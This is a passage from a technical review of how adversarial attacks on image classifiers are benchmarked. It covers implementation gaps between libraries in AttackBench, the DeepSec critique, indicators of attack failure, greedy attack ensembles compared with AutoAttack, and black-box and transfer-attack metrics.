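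The limit counts forward and backward passes equally, which seems reasonable. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, AdvLib's version of FAB made 1,979 passes per image, 82% of them backward, in 288 seconds. Its version of FMN made 1,998, half of them backward, in 275 seconds.

Attacks can do different amounts of work under the same limit. One-step attacks used only about 60 passes per image, while the original version of Auto-PGD averaged 1,530 under ℓ1. An attack that stops early could have used its remaining passes for restarts.

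### What the search over ε costs

A fixed-budget attack needs a search over ε before its distances can be compared with those of a minimum-norm attack. AttackBench's ten-run search starts at ε = 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞.

The search can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because each run has only about 100 steps and may miss an example within its budget. Suppose that an image's nearest adversarial example under ℓ∞ is 5.3/255 away. In units of 1/255, the search first succeeds at 8 and later tries 6. If the run at 6 fails by chance, the search tries only budgets above 6 from then on. Even if all the later runs succeed, it ends at about 6.06, which is 14% too large.

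A minimum-norm attack can use all 1,000 steps in one search, so fixed-budget attacks start at a disadvantage. This disadvantage is not always serious, since Auto-PGD tied for the best ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10, with 92.9%. Someone who only wants to test ε = 8/255 could skip the search and spend all 2,000 passes at that budget. AttackBench may therefore understate how well fixed-budget attacks do at a single ε.

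### Passes and seconds

Two attacks can make a similar number of passes through the model but take very different amounts of time. In the main ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 from Cinà and colleagues, Auto-PGD took 892 seconds, while PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack from 2021, took 280. Their extended results show that both times come from the same adversarially trained model, and also include a second version of Auto-PGD.

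| Attack and code | Score | Passes per image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, original | 97% | 1,850 | 892 |
| Auto-PGD, AdvLib | 96% | 1,990 | 284 |
| PDPGD, AdvLib | 97% | 1,996 | 280 |

AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD is about as fast as PDPGD, so the algorithm is not inherently slow. Other versions are probably slower because of how their code handles batches. AttackBench processes 128 CIFAR-10 images at a time, and after the first step of the search over ε, the images need different values of ε. Only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks accept a separate ε for each image. With other code, the benchmark presumably has to split the batch into smaller groups, so the graphics processor works on fewer images at once.

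A test with one image at a time supports this explanation. With batches under ℓ∞, the Foolbox library's version of the basic iterative method (BIM) took 692 seconds and PDPGD 285. With single images, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PDPGD 12.4.

Running time also includes work outside the model. The ART library's ℓ∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack took 2,314 seconds to make about as many passes as PDPGD. Counting passes is therefore better for comparing algorithms across laboratories, while running time matters more to someone choosing a program to run. A budget that counts running time, like the one Sheatsley and colleagues used, would favour AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD over the original.

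### One name, several programs

The choice of library can matter far more than the choice of attack. The table compares two versions of each of four attacks under ℓ2, on the same CIFAR-10 model as above. With no limit on ε, every version succeeded on at least 99% of the images.

| Attack | Higher-scoring version | Score | Lower-scoring version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | Original | 96.4% | Foolbox | 48.0% |
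| Auto-PGD | Original | 96.0% | ART | 54.3% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 95.3% | ART | 23.8% |
| PGD | TorchAttacks | 94.9% | AdvLib | 29.4% |

The higher-scoring versions of the four attacks are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, but the two versions of each attack are 42 to 72 points apart. An experimenter could make any of the four come first or last by choosing which library to use for each.

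The same implementation can do well under one norm and badly under another, so avoiding one bad library would not solve the problem. AdvLib has many of the best versions, but its PGD did badly here under ℓ2 while averaging 93.2% under ℓ∞. Foolbox's FMN also did badly under ℓ2, but under ℓ1 it matched the original on all five CIFAR-10 models.

Finding the cause of a gap is harder than finding the gap. Cinà and colleagues blame ART's five restarts for Auto-PGD's low ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 (26%, against about 91% for the original). But there are reasons to doubt that restarts explain the whole gap:

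- The ART version averaged only 1,176 passes per image, well below the limit, although some images may still have reached it.
- Under ℓ2, the ART version scored about 96% on two of the five models, close to the original.
- The results label the original code "APGD-ℓ1", a version that Croce and Hein designed for this norm in 2021, while the ART entry is plain "APGD". The two programs may therefore use different algorithms.

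The gap on ImageNet between the original Auto-PGD and AdvLib's version, which uses a different loss, is also hard to explain. Under ℓ2, the original scored 36.2% and AdvLib's version 95.9%, and the gap under ℓ∞ is about as large. But the original scored 98% under ℓ1. If it used cross-entropy under ℓ1 too, the loss alone probably does not explain its low scores under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Two reruns would help to settle these questions: ART's version with one restart, and AdvLib's with cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues report neither.

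### Crashes and attacks that never start

Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors in the code they tested and describe three that cause crashes:

- The original code for Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point.
- The DeepFool attack in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, because the code looks for an entry that doesn't exist.
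- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes when it pulls a perturbation back within its budget.

An attack's code can fail without crashing, which is harder to notice. TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD ran on batches, but it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never searched for adversarial examples. When it received one image at a time, it was among the best ℓ∞ attacks, scoring 98.5%.

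AttackBench's own results also need care. On the model in the table, the batched TorchAttacks run was counted as successful on 7.6% of images under ℓ2, presumably the ones the model gets wrong without an attack. By AttackBench's formula, such a run should score 0, but the extended results give it 70.9%. The scores of other attacks with very low success rates may also be unreliable.

Foolbox's version of the boundary-following attack also seems to have barely started. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, it made 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, and succeeded on 5.4% of images. The attack matched or beat its rivals in almost all of Brendel and colleagues' own tests, so its place among the worst entries in AttackBench is weak evidence against the algorithm.

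The AttackBench team warns on its project page that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. The team names no published result that changed because of these errors, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### How to detect a failed attack

Software can check for some attack failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six of them, with a test and a remedy for each.

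| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the part of the model that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation during the backward pass |
| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many random changes |
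| The code returns the wrong point | The last point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point |
| The attack stops too early | In the last ten steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The example fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
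| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Returning the wrong point is purely a coding error. An attack can cross the decision boundary at step 30 and cross back at step 31. If the program returns only its last point, the user may conclude that the image is robust. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks.

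In the original test of k-winners-take-all, a CIFAR-10 defence, this error affected 23% of the images. The test reported 67% robust accuracy, and returning the best point alone would have lowered it to about 44%. The defence also has noisy gradients, and fixing the other failures lowered robust accuracy to 9%.

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests and remedies to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table also shows the better of two Auto-PGD runs, one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss.

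| Defence | Original test | Better Auto-PGD run | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random changes to the input | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of varied models | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Detector by Sotgiu and colleagues | 75% | 2% | 3% |

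Auto-PGD did about as well as the repaired attacks on four of the defences, but only with the right loss function. With cross-entropy, it left the distillation defence at 99% accuracy. On the other three defences, neither loss function was enough, because the attack did not handle the noise or the image compression.

Pintor and colleagues chose the defences partly because earlier work had shown that most of these original tests were wrong, so the results don't show how common the failures are. To check for false alarms, they also tested an undefended model and an adversarially trained one, and neither triggered any of the six indicators.

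A warning does not show how far off a result is. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD against six published robust models with no limit on the perturbation. The attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they call those models' evaluations unreliable. But an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well at ε = 8/255. On similar models, Yao and colleagues' much broader search differed from AutoAttack by less than 0.1 percentage points. A lack of warnings doesn't prove success either, because the tests cover only known failures.

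AttackBench's wrapper fixes the wrong-point error for every attack by saving the best result. This makes the comparison of algorithms fairer, but someone who runs the same library without the wrapper may get worse results than AttackBench reports.

### The DeepSec dispute

Researchers can introduce flaws when they rewrite attacks without comparing them with existing code, as happened in an earlier benchmark. In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a common testing platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

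| Attack on MNIST | Success in DeepSec | Success elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's version, on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier paper |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier paper |

The one-step result is the strongest evidence of a coding error, because both programs attacked the same model. The last two comparisons are weaker evidence because the earlier paper attacked a different model.

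Carlini also ran DeepSec's one-step attack 16 times. Its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, a large spread for an attack with no random element of its own. The 66% result is almost five standard deviations above that average, so chance does not explain it. But DeepSec reported no error bars, and the spread is large enough to make many smaller differences between attacks in DeepSec meaningless.

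DeepSec also made a weaker attack look stronger than another by counting different images for each. Both attacks aim for the class the model considers least likely, but one takes a single step and the other takes many. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, DeepSec reported a success rate of 39% for the single-step attack and 16.3% for the iterative one.

However, DeepSec made its adversarial examples on an undefended model and tried only the successful ones on the defended model. The single-step attack fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, and about 52 of those examples also fooled the defended model. The iterative attack fooled the undefended model on all 1,000 images, and 163 of those examples also fooled the defended model. The iterative attack therefore had a lower percentage but about three times as many known successes against the defended model. DeepSec did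 not test the single-step attack's other 866 examples on the defended model.

The DeepSec paper left out some settings. Carlini noted in an early draft of his critique that DeepSec's Carlini-Wagner attack used five binary-search steps where the original used ten, although this setting often has little effect.

In a GitHub thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), one of DeepSec's authors defended making the examples on an undefended model. The author pointed out that the paper covered only attackers who know the model but not the defence. The author also argued that attacks tailored to a defence depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a tailored attack is the best one. Carlini answered that the paper should then state this limit in its abstract and conclusions, and added that a conference speaker had already cited DeepSec as evidence that defences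 work against attackers with full access.

The reply's point about skill is reasonable, since a fixed procedure is easier to repeat than a tailored attack. But the reply does not address the low success rates of DeepSec's attack code. CleverHans already had working versions of all four attacks, and running them on the same model could have revealed the problem.

### Algorithm or implementation?

A benchmark score directly measures a particular program, with its version and default settings. If any version finds small perturbations, which anyone can check on the model, then the algorithm can find them, but a
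 version's poor result may be due to the algorithm, a default setting or a bug.

Agreement between versions makes a low score more convincing. Under ℓ1, the original, AdvLib and Foolbox versions of FMN had the same score, to the nearest percentage point, on all five CIFAR-10 models, including only 75% on the model trained for provable robustness. A bug in one library is therefore unlikely to explain that 75%, unless the versions share code. Under ℓ2, Foolbox's version scored 26 to 48 points below the original on every model, so its results should not count against FMN in general.

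Cinà and colleagues report the best implementation of each attack in their list of top performers. This is a sensible way to judge algorithms, but it favours attacks that several libraries include, because those attacks have more chances of being implemented well. PDPGD has only one implementation in the benchmark. If it had a bug, PDPGD would rank lower than it should, and readers would have no second implementation to check it against.

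## Which attacks do best under equal conditions, and is one enough?

AttackBench allows every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scores it by how close its robustness curve is to that of the whole attack pool. The table shows the three best attacks for each norm and dataset in the results Cinà and colleagues published in April 2025. Where several libraries include an attack, the score is for the best version.

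| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, Auto-PGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, targeted Auto-PGD 94.8% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9%, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1%, BIM 97.3% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5%, BIM 94.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

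VFGA is a fast ℓ0 attack that stops early. It needed only about 400 passes per image on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it failed on more than a third of the images even with no limit on ε.

The ImageNet scores are mostly higher, but this doesn't mean the attacks work better there. The ImageNet pools are smaller under three of the four norms, and none of the ImageNet models has misleading gradients or training for provable robustness, the two defences that are hardest to attack on CIFAR-10.

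New attacks can change these scores. In August 2025, AttackBench's website still gave the paper's totals of 20 attacks and 102 implementations. The project's software package also lists SuperDF, a DeepFool variant that was not in the paper, but gives no score for it.

### How the leaders work

σ-zero replaces the number of changed values, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation:

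δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ), where σ is a small constant.

If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sum is close to the true count when the changes are large, and it has a slope that gradient descent can follow. After each step, σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the attack fools the model and lowers it when the model answers correctly.

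PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) minimises the perturbation's size plus a weighted penalty for correct answers, much like the Carlini-Wagner attack. But instead of repeating the attack for each weight, it adjusts the weight during a single run, raising it while the model is still right and lowering it once the model is fooled. A separate step, which depends on the norm, then shrinks the perturbation. Under ℓ1, EAD uses the same step.

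DDN uses the gradient only for the direction of each step, then rescales the whole perturbation to length ε. It reduces ε slightly after a success and increases it slightly after a failure.

Targeted Auto-PGD runs Auto-PGD towards several wrong classes and keeps the closest adversarial example. Both versions of Auto-PGD need a search over ε, so the runs that produced these scores were much shorter than those of the minimum-norm attacks.

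Cinà and colleagues identify two features common among the leading attacks. Nearly all of them rescale or project the gradient, so a very small gradient doesn't lead to a very small step. None of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size.

These features are plausible reasons for success, but the benchmark did not test each one by removing it. BIM keeps its step size fixed during a run and still scored within about three points of the best attack under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The features also don't guarantee a good result, since the ART library's version of BIM scored only 22.6% under ℓ2.

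### Equal averages, different weaknesses

In a 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the attacks that consistently do best, but this holds only when each is used with the right norm. PDPGD, for example, leads under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scores 39.3% under ℓ0, and its five ℓ2 scores average about 76%.

The results also vary between models. The table gives ℓ2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models in Cinà and colleagues' extended results. ALMA (augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks) is another attack that adjusts its penalty weight as it runs.

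| Model | DDN | Auto-PGD | FAB | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Trained for provable robustness | 88.7% | 81.1% | 86.1% | 82.8% |
| Trained to resist unfamiliar attacks | 97.9% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 62.5% |
| Misleading gradients | 83.2% | 92.8% | 1.2% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
| Average | 92.9% | 92.9% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

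DDN and Auto-PGD have the same average, but DDN is 7.6 points ahead on the provably trained model and Auto-PGD is 9.6 points ahead on the one with misleading gradients. ALMA is the best or joint best of all 42 implementations on two models, but its average is not among the top five.

FAB did badly on only one model, the one with misleading gradients. It fooled that model on 98% of images, but almost always with very large perturbations. Without that model, FAB would average 94.0% and rank second to DDN. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which defences the benchmark includes, and five models are a small sample.

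Any of these four attacks would probably give a fairly good estimate of an ordinary adversarially trained model's robustness. But the chosen attack may fail badly on a new kind of defence, and someone who runs only that attack can't tell that another would have done much better.

Even the best single attack does worse than the pool of all 42 implementations. On the provably trained model, the best one scored 88.7%, so different attacks must have found the smallest perturbations for different images. But the pool also used far more computation, up to 42 × 2,000 = 84,000 passes per image. To find out whether variety itself helps, we need to compare combinations of attacks under a fixed total budget.

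### Dividing a fixed budget among attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) builds such combinations. Scionis and colleagues used 30 adversarially trained models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 of the models to build the ensembles and the other 13 to test them.

The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, the closely related PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. The new attack chooses steps the way Auto-PGD does but adapts ε during the run, like FMN. When it halves its step size, it continues from the best adversarial example found so far.

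Each of the seven attacks has one ordinary run and nine runs aimed at the most likely wrong classes. Five of the attacks also have five restarts from random points. A run lasts at most 1,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues first did every run at full length and recorded the best distance every 10 queries, so they could calculate the result of any division of the budget without running the attacks again. They then divided the budget as follows.

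1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. List every way to raise one run to a higher level, in multiples of 100 queries up to 1,000. A restart is allowed only if the attack's ordinary run is already included, and a run aimed at a less likely class can't get more queries than one aimed at a likelier class.
3. For each option, divide the gain in the ensemble's average optimality score by the number of extra queries.
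4. Choose the option with the highest result, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the score.

Suppose 100 more queries for one run would raise the score by 0.3 points, and 500 more for another would raise it by 1 point. The first option gains 0.003 points per query and the second 0.002, so the rule selects the first. The rule is called greedy because it takes the best option at each stage without planning ahead, so it may miss the best overall division of queries.

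Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue later. The largest ensembles divide their queries like this:

| Norm | Queries in the 12,000-query ensemble |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | Minimum-norm Auto-PGD 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
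| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, minimum-norm Auto-PGD 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | Minimum-norm Auto-PGD 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

Every 12,000-query ensemble uses three attacks, although the rule could have assigned all the queries to one attack with restarts (15 runs of up to 1,000 queries each). The 4,000-query ensembles also use three, except the ℓ∞ one, which uses only minimum-norm Auto-PGD and FMN. This is good evidence that variety helps when total computation is fixed, but Scionis and colleagues do not report a direct comparison with one attack that gets the whole budget, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

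DDN, the joint leader under ℓ2 in AttackBench, got no queries at any budget. The rule allocates queries based only on what an attack adds to the others, and a strong attack that succeeds on the same images as ALMA and PDGD may add very little. ALMA's large share is consistent with AttackBench, where it did best on a model with adversarial training.

PDPGD's 3,200 queries under ℓ0 and its AttackBench score of 39.3% are for different versions of the attack, because Scionis and colleagues replaced its shrinking step under ℓ0 with one that produces sparser perturbations. They otherwise ran the existing attacks at their default settings, and tuning them might change the shares.

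Building the ensembles also took a lot of computation that isn't counted in the query budgets. Under ℓ∞, the pool has 60 runs if we count Auto-PGD's two losses separately. With 1,000 queries per image, running them all on 1,000 images and 17 models takes about a billion queries. People who use the finished ensembles don't have to repeat this work.

### Ensembles against AutoAttack

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one ε per run, so Scionis and colleagues reconstructed its curve by running it at ten values of ε for each model and joining the results with straight lines. They also compared the methods directly at AutoAttack's usual ε, which on CIFAR-10 is 12 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. The table shows average optimality scores on the 13 held-out models, and how often the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

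| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Matched or beat the whole curve | Matched or beat at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The evidence for the ensembles is strongest under ℓ2. At the usual ε, the largest ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 15.5%, a difference of 48 images out of 1,000. The 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at this ε, and it used fewer queries on seven of them.

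Under ℓ∞, the evidence is mixed. The ensemble leads on whole curves by only about 0.3 points, and some of that lead may come from the straight lines drawn between AutoAttack's points. Curves often flatten at large ε, so a straight line can lie above the true curve and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. For example, if AutoAttack's true curve falls from 10% at ε = 1 to 2% at ε = 1.5 and 0% at ε = 2, a straight line from the first point to the last gives 5% at ε = 1.5.

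At the usual ℓ∞ budget, where no interpolation is needed, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Because it stops at the first success, it averaged at most 6,691 queries per image on any held-out model under ℓ∞. AutoAttack is still a good choice for someone who only needs robust accuracy at 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The ensembles are more useful for measuring a whole curve, because AutoAttack would have to be run again at every ε.

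AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare against. The largest ℓ0 ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models, but this score is relative only to the full pool of σ-zero, PDPGD and FMN runs, so it doesn't measure how much a different ℓ0 attack would add.

### What the ensembles show about defences

Scionis and colleagues also used the largest ensembles to rank the 30 models by the area under their robustness curves. The table shows the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, each named after its paper's lead author.

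| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The top-ranked model under each norm was trained for that norm. The Gowal model ranks first under ℓ∞, the most common norm in published tests, but in the bottom half under the other three. Training for several norms gave the Maini model high ranks under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but only 15th place under ℓ∞.

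These models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training norm. A second Rade model is a closer comparison because it has the same ResNet-18 design but was trained for ℓ∞. It ranks 9th under ℓ∞, ahead of the ℓ2 version, but 19th under ℓ0, 16th under ℓ1 and 13th under ℓ2. A team that tested only ℓ∞ would choose it over the ℓ2 version, which does much better under the other three norms.

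On ImageNet, the same few models rank near the top under every norm. All ten models were trained for ℓ∞, which may be why their order changes less between norms.

Rankings also change with ε. Under ℓ2, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang has 71.1% robust accuracy at the usual ε of 0.5, and the Maini model has 58.9%. The curves cross at a larger ε, and over the whole range the Maini model scores slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. That higher score doesn't make it the better choice for someone concerned only with perturbations up to 0.5.

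The ranking of the defences was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and changed only slightly in the other two. The smallest ensemble is therefore usually enough to rank models like these.

More queries can only lower a model's curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a weak defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000. They compare the Maini and Gowal models this way under ℓ∞ and reject the Maini model after a third of the full budget.

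However, this is conclusive only for the ensemble they used. The established model's curve is also an upper bound, so a different attack could still push it below the new model's. The risk is small for two ordinary adversarially trained models with a wide gap between them. It is larger if one of them hides its gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues say that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully, and their results on 30 models don't show how badly it would fail.

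### Designers who test their own attacks

Members of the AttackBench team designed several of the attacks in their ranking. Antonio Emanuele Cinà, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio worked on σ-zero, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed worked on DDN and ALMA, and Pintor, Biggio and Fabio Roli worked on FMN. Rony also wrote AdvLib, the library with many of the best implementations. Pintor, Biggio and Roli co-wrote *Adversarial Frontiers*, which takes its existing attacks from AdvLib and adds a new one.

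This doesn't make the results wrong. Anyone can check a perturbation on the model, and two attacks from other researchers, PDPGD and Auto-PGD, also lead some of the rankings. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, the greedy rule gave FMN few queries under most norms.

The AttackBench team's familiarity with its own attacks is more likely to matter in how it set up the tests. The benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 ordinary steps. Cinà and colleagues justify this length by citing four papers, three of which have team members as authors. The limit suits minimum-norm attacks like DDN and FMN better than attacks that need a search over ε.

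The results also depend on which attacks are compared. σ-zero's 13-point lead under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10 is the largest in the benchmark, but σ-zero was compared with only four other attacks. These did not include the ℓ0 version of Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack, which had narrowly beaten FMN in an earlier test with tuning for each image. A comparison by researchers who designed none of these attacks, with more ℓ0 attacks and a longer limit, would be a useful check.

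## What changes when the attacker cannot see inside the model?

Most of the attacks compared so far use the model's gradients, which an attacker usually can't compute when the model is behind a web service. Attacks in this black-box setting differ in what the attacker can use instead.

- A score-based attack sends inputs to the target model and receives a score or probability for each class. Square Attack is an example.
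- A decision-based attack receives only the predicted class.
- A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. It then tries them on the target, also called the victim.

For score-based and decision-based attacks, a query means one call to the target model, because the attacker can't make backward passes.

### Success, distance and queries

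*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack with two limits, a perturbation budget ε and a maximum number of queries. Such an attack can be measured by whether it succeeds, how large a perturbation it needs and how many queries it makes. Fixing one still leaves a trade-off between the other two. At a fixed ε, for example, an attack succeeds more often if it can make more queries.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) compared three score-based attacks on an Inception v3 network. NES estimates the gradient from the difference in loss between the image with random noise added and the image with the same noise subtracted. Bandits improves such estimates by reusing earlier ones and treating neighbouring pixels alike. The paper's own attack changes each block of pixels by +ε or −ε, keeps the signs that raise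 the loss, and then splits the blocks into smaller ones, without estimating gradients. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

| ε | Attack | Success | Mean queries when successful | Mean queries on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | NES | 48.2% | 3,598 | 3,598 |
| 0.01 | Bandits | 72.4% | 2,318 | 1,052 |
| 0.01 | Moon and colleagues | 81.3% | 2,141 | 852 |
| 0.05 | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 1,660 |
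| 0.05 | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 603 |
| 0.05 | Moon and colleagues | 98.5% | 722 | 376 |

Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased every attack's success rate and cut its mean number of queries by more than half. Testing an attack at a large ε can therefore make it look efficient.

The mean number of queries can also make the more successful attack look worse. Suppose attack A fools 50 of 100 images with 100 queries each, and attack B fools the same 50 just as quickly and the other 50 with 900 queries each. B's mean over the images it fools is 500 queries and A's is 100, although B does at least as well on every image. Moon and colleagues avoid this by also comparing queries on the images that NES, the weakest attack, had fooled. At ε = 0.01, their attack's advantage over Bandits grows from 8% fewer queries to 19% fewer. But this comparison leaves out the hard images, which could be included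 by counting each failure as the maximum number of queries. With a limit of 1,000, A would average 550 queries and B 500.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of the images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other score-based attack on 100%, so success rates could no longer distinguish those other attacks.

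The best score-based attacks at every budget also used surrogate models to guide their search. Counting only queries to the target leaves out the passes through the surrogate and the work of obtaining it, so this measure favours these attacks over those that use only the target.

### Decision-based attacks start with a success

A decision-based attack usually works like this:

1. Start from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as a picture of something else.
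2. Propose a change that brings this input closer to the original image.
3. Query the model, and accept the change only if the answer is still wrong.
4. Repeat until the queries run out.

Every point the attack keeps is misclassified, so success is guaranteed as long as the attack can find a starting point. The remaining trade-off is between distance and the number of queries. Zheng and colleagues plot it by holding success at 100% and showing how the mean squared error falls as queries increase. CISA, an attack that also uses a surrogate, reduced the error fastest at the beginning. The OPT and Sign-OPT attacks still had large errors after many queries.

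These curves can cross, as robustness curves can. Suppose attack A reaches a distance of 8 after 1,000 queries and 2 after 10,000, while attack B reaches 5 and 3. B is better at 1,000 queries and A is better at 10,000. If a paper sets ε = 4 and reports only whether each attack succeeds within that distance, the two look the same, because both fail at 1,000 queries and succeed at 10,000.

The difference in query counts between score-based and decision-based attacks mostly reflects how much information each receives. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks need only dozens of queries to produce an adversarial example, while decision-based attacks need thousands.

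Some queries may also cause the attacker more trouble than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that existing decision-based attacks treat all queries as equal. But a service might, for example, suspend users who upload too many images that its filter flags. If a flagged query counts as ten ordinary ones, an attack with 400 flagged queries out of 1,000 uses the equivalent of 4,600 ordinary queries, while one with 100 flagged out of 1,000 uses the equivalent of 1,900.

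### Equal ℓ∞ budgets can hide unequal ℓ2 distances

Papers on transfer attacks usually give every attack the same ℓ∞ budget and compare success rates on the victim models. The budget limits how much each input value can change, but not how many values change by the maximum amount.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, tested whether differences in ℓ2 distance matter when comparing how well ℓ∞ attacks transfer. They report root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16, the largest possible RMSE is 16. PGD typically reaches about 7, and versions of PGD with momentum reach about 12. The one-step attack comes close to 16 because it changes nearly every value by the full budget.

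The study used seven attacks that differ in their optimiser, such as plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam. Chen and colleagues ran them on four surrogate models and measured the average error rate of nine victims, three of them adversarially trained. Each experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, minus those the surrogate already got wrong. There were three tests:

- They stopped every attack at the same loss on the surrogate. Attacks with larger ℓ2 distances generally transferred better, with a small exception for plain gradient descent.
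- They added a term to the loss that rewarded a larger ℓ2 distance, and again stopped at the same cross-entropy. Every attack transferred better than before.
- They stopped every attack at an RMSE of 15. Almost all the differences between attacks disappeared, for all four surrogates.

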